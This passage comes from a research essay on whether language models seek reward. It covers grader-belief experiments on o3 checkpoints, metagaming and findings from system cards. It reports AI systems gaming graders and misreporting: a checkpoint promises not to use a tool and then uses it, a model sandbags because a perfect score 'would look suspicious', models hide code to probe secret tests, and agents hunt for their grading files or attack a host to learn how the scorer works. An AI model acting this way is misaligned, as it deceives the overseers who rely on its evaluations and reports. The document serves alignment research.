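On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers estimated a probability of almost exactly 1 that the average grader gap had grown for each opponent. For the pairs without a grader, the probabilities ranged from 0.62 to 0.98. Even a probability of 0.98 doesn't imply a large change, because with thousands of samples a small change can be nearly certain.

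The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but the grader's advantage over users probably shrank on a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma. In 20 of the 30 comparisons on the ten fraught tasks, the probability of growth was above 0.95.

One rival explanation is that later checkpoints made more use of the documents. Every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often while coding, and nearly all those mentions concerned the grader. Among the attempts with the longest reasoning on the fraught tasks, the share mentioning any of the claims rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only attempts that recalled the claims correctly, but this left very few attempts from the early checkpoint. Part of the rise may therefore have come from training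 making the model think about its grader more often, a tendency labelled p in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, without making it give those thoughts more weight.

Graders also have more to do with code than company leaders or European law do, so more intensive reasoning about programming might lead a model to consider graders. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide but haven't yet done so.

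### Keeping a promise

The same method can test whether a model's honesty depends on its grader. The researchers wrote documents about tasks that an agent can finish only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands that the agent finish the task.

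The test puts the model in a similar position. It has to write a program with a restricted editing tool, and a supervisor will grant it access only if it promises never to use that tool. The researchers counted how often it made the promise and then used the tool anyway, in about 300 attempts per condition:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
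|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty made little difference to it, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from lying. Both sets of documents about honesty made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than it originally had, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

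In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it stopped, so it made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model faces consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

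A model like the late checkpoint could pass an honesty test because it guessed that the test rewarded honesty. Its result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects a different grader or no grader at all.

### What the grader gap leaves open

The grader gap cannot show whether a model wants reward for its own sake. A model that pleased its grader to avoid modification, or to gain influence later, would behave the same way while someone was watching.

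The o3 results also don't show how the released o3 behaves, because OpenAI applied safety training afterwards. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released model scored lower than both checkpoints tested, probably because of that training. The paper also quotes an earlier observation from OpenAI's work that reasoning about reward increased again when models had further capabilities training after safety training, though nobody had studied this in depth. Two other released models, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, had gaps of 33 and 2 points, which suggests that models differ in whether they act on what they believe the grader rewards.

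The evidence for a rise comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and each rate comes from a single round of document training. Repeating one such round five times on a smaller model gave results within 6 points of each other, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, it could mean either that what the grader rewards doesn't affect the model's behavior or that the recipe failed.

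Future models might also recognise the planted beliefs as false. The researchers searched about 80,000 attempts for signs of this and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about graders was a trick. The search would have missed any doubts that a model didn't write down.

### When the prompt states the grader's preference

Højmark and colleagues also tried describing the conflict in the prompt, which takes fewer resources, and got different results. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint favoured the grader, but the gap did not consistently grow between them. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap against the leadership stayed at about 50. When it appeared in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

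Small changes of wording could reverse the result. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model with safety training, favoured the grader over users by 40 points when the conflict was in the user's message. With the label "subtle_bug" added to the start of that message, it favoured users by 5 points.

The researchers think the main problem is that models take the stated conflict for a test and try to work out what the tester wants. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers trust the document method partly because it shows the increase they expected. The probabilities close to 1 account only for chance variation in the samples, not for the possibility that the method is misleading. The disagreement between the two methods is therefore a reason to be less confident in the increase than those probabilities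 suggest.

### Reasoning about oversight

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a task presents. For example, a model asked to repair a program for a fictional company might reason about which hidden tests will check the repair. OpenAI, which also published the work, reports that such reasoning increased during part of o3's capabilities training, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. Awareness of being evaluated, a related measure, rose from 2 per cent at the early o3 checkpoint to 20.6 per cent at the late one, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

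A model can metagame without seeking reward, for instance by working out what the grader wants and then doing what the user asked. Schoen and Nitishinskaya study this reasoning because a model would need it to get around monitoring, though they don't regard it as harmful in itself. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the same stretch of training.

A critical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming. It objects to one in which the late o3 checkpoint answers a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Such a question prompts a model to think about its circumstances, so the answer is weak evidence that the model does this habitually. The objection applies less to the increase in such reasoning during games and ordinary capability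 tests.

### Evidence from other frontier models

Højmark and colleagues collect relevant findings from system cards, the reports developers publish with most major models on the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes versions from early in training that speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

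The card for Claude Fable 5 also reports an intervention on the network. Probes showed that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation affected behaviour. But Anthropic describes most of the changes as superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic and presentational habits that graders encourage. It also found that the representation was less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments.

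Reports of cheating are more dramatic but harder to interpret. METR, which tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. In August 2026, METR also reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

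After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, Claude Mythos Preview submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple desire for the highest score wouldn't explain this. The model may have been trying to satisfy a grader that it expected to look beyond the score, or to avoid the consequences of discovery.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence of motive

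In some transcripts, the model's motive looks obvious. In one, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The late o3 checkpoint reasons that it should produce an even number and answers 4. Counting such examples can overstate or understate how often the model acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

A model can act to satisfy a grader without writing that it is doing so. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, another language model judged that the two o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. These labels are noisy, but they suggest that the checkpoints sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader. Training that penalises a model for writing about graders could widen this gap by teaching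 it not to write such thoughts down.

A model can also write at length about its grader and still not do what it says the grader rewards. In one attempt, the late checkpoint wrote that it needed the grader's preferred quotation marks to score well. It then wrote that the test might be about loyalty to OpenAI, and used the marks that the leadership preferred. More often, the reasoning covers so many theories about the test that no single thought clearly leads to the action.

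A commenter on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* says that when a model is inclined to do something an aligned assistant obviously shouldn't, it often talks itself into believing the developers really wanted it. Its written reasons may then justify behaviour that training had already made likely. The grader gap avoids this problem because it compares the behaviour of two copies and doesn't depend on what either one writes.

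### How the four positions read the results

The document experiments support the second of the four positions more than the others. A habit stamped in by reward can't respond to a description of a new reward, just as the Q-learner in the maze couldn't use the news about the pressure plates. The late o3 checkpoint did respond, before it received any reward for doing so, and it came from ordinary training that wasn't intended to produce this behaviour. It also gave up finishing its task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a fixed drive to finish tasks can't explain its behaviour. The experiments don't show an agent planning to take control of its reward. The closest evidence is that both o3 checkpoints, when they had access to a command line, often looked for the files that graded them, in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts on some tests, though this doesn't by itself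 show an intention to cheat.

Turner can argue that none of this meets the standard he set for being wrong, because a model that breaks a promise to finish a program has not given up the task for the sake of reward. He could also explain the rise in his own terms, since a language model working on coding tasks with hidden tests has many occasions to think about its grader just before it succeeds, and reward then makes such thoughts more likely. But he would then be conceding much of what his critics expected, because ordinary training would be moving a model towards the kind of agent he thought it would not produce.

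On Byrnes's view, a grader's approval could be another thing a model has learned to value because it came before reward. The documents would then have changed what the model predicts will win approval, but not what it values. Researchers could test his reading against the second position by convincing a model that a grader's verdict no longer affects its reward. If the model still tried to please that grader, it would be pursuing approval itself rather than the reward that approval used to bring.

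Mallen's account fits the results most easily, partly because it rules out little. Reward-seekers, influence-seekers and schemers would all follow the grader in these tests. He also expected that developers could redirect such models just by describing a new reward, and the documents seem to have had that effect. The results are stronger evidence against the other motives on his list, since neither a steady wish to do what the developers intended nor a collection of narrow habits would make a model's honesty depend on its grader.

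The odd-number transcript doesn't rule out a schemer. A schemer has good reason to hide, so a model that ignores a user this openly is more likely to want the reward itself. But a schemer might also judge that nobody would retrain a model heavily over a toy example, and that it had little to lose. Redwood proposed honest tests to settle this kind of question. They would be hard to run on the late o3 checkpoint, because it tends to speculate at length about what the testers really want when reward is mentioned.
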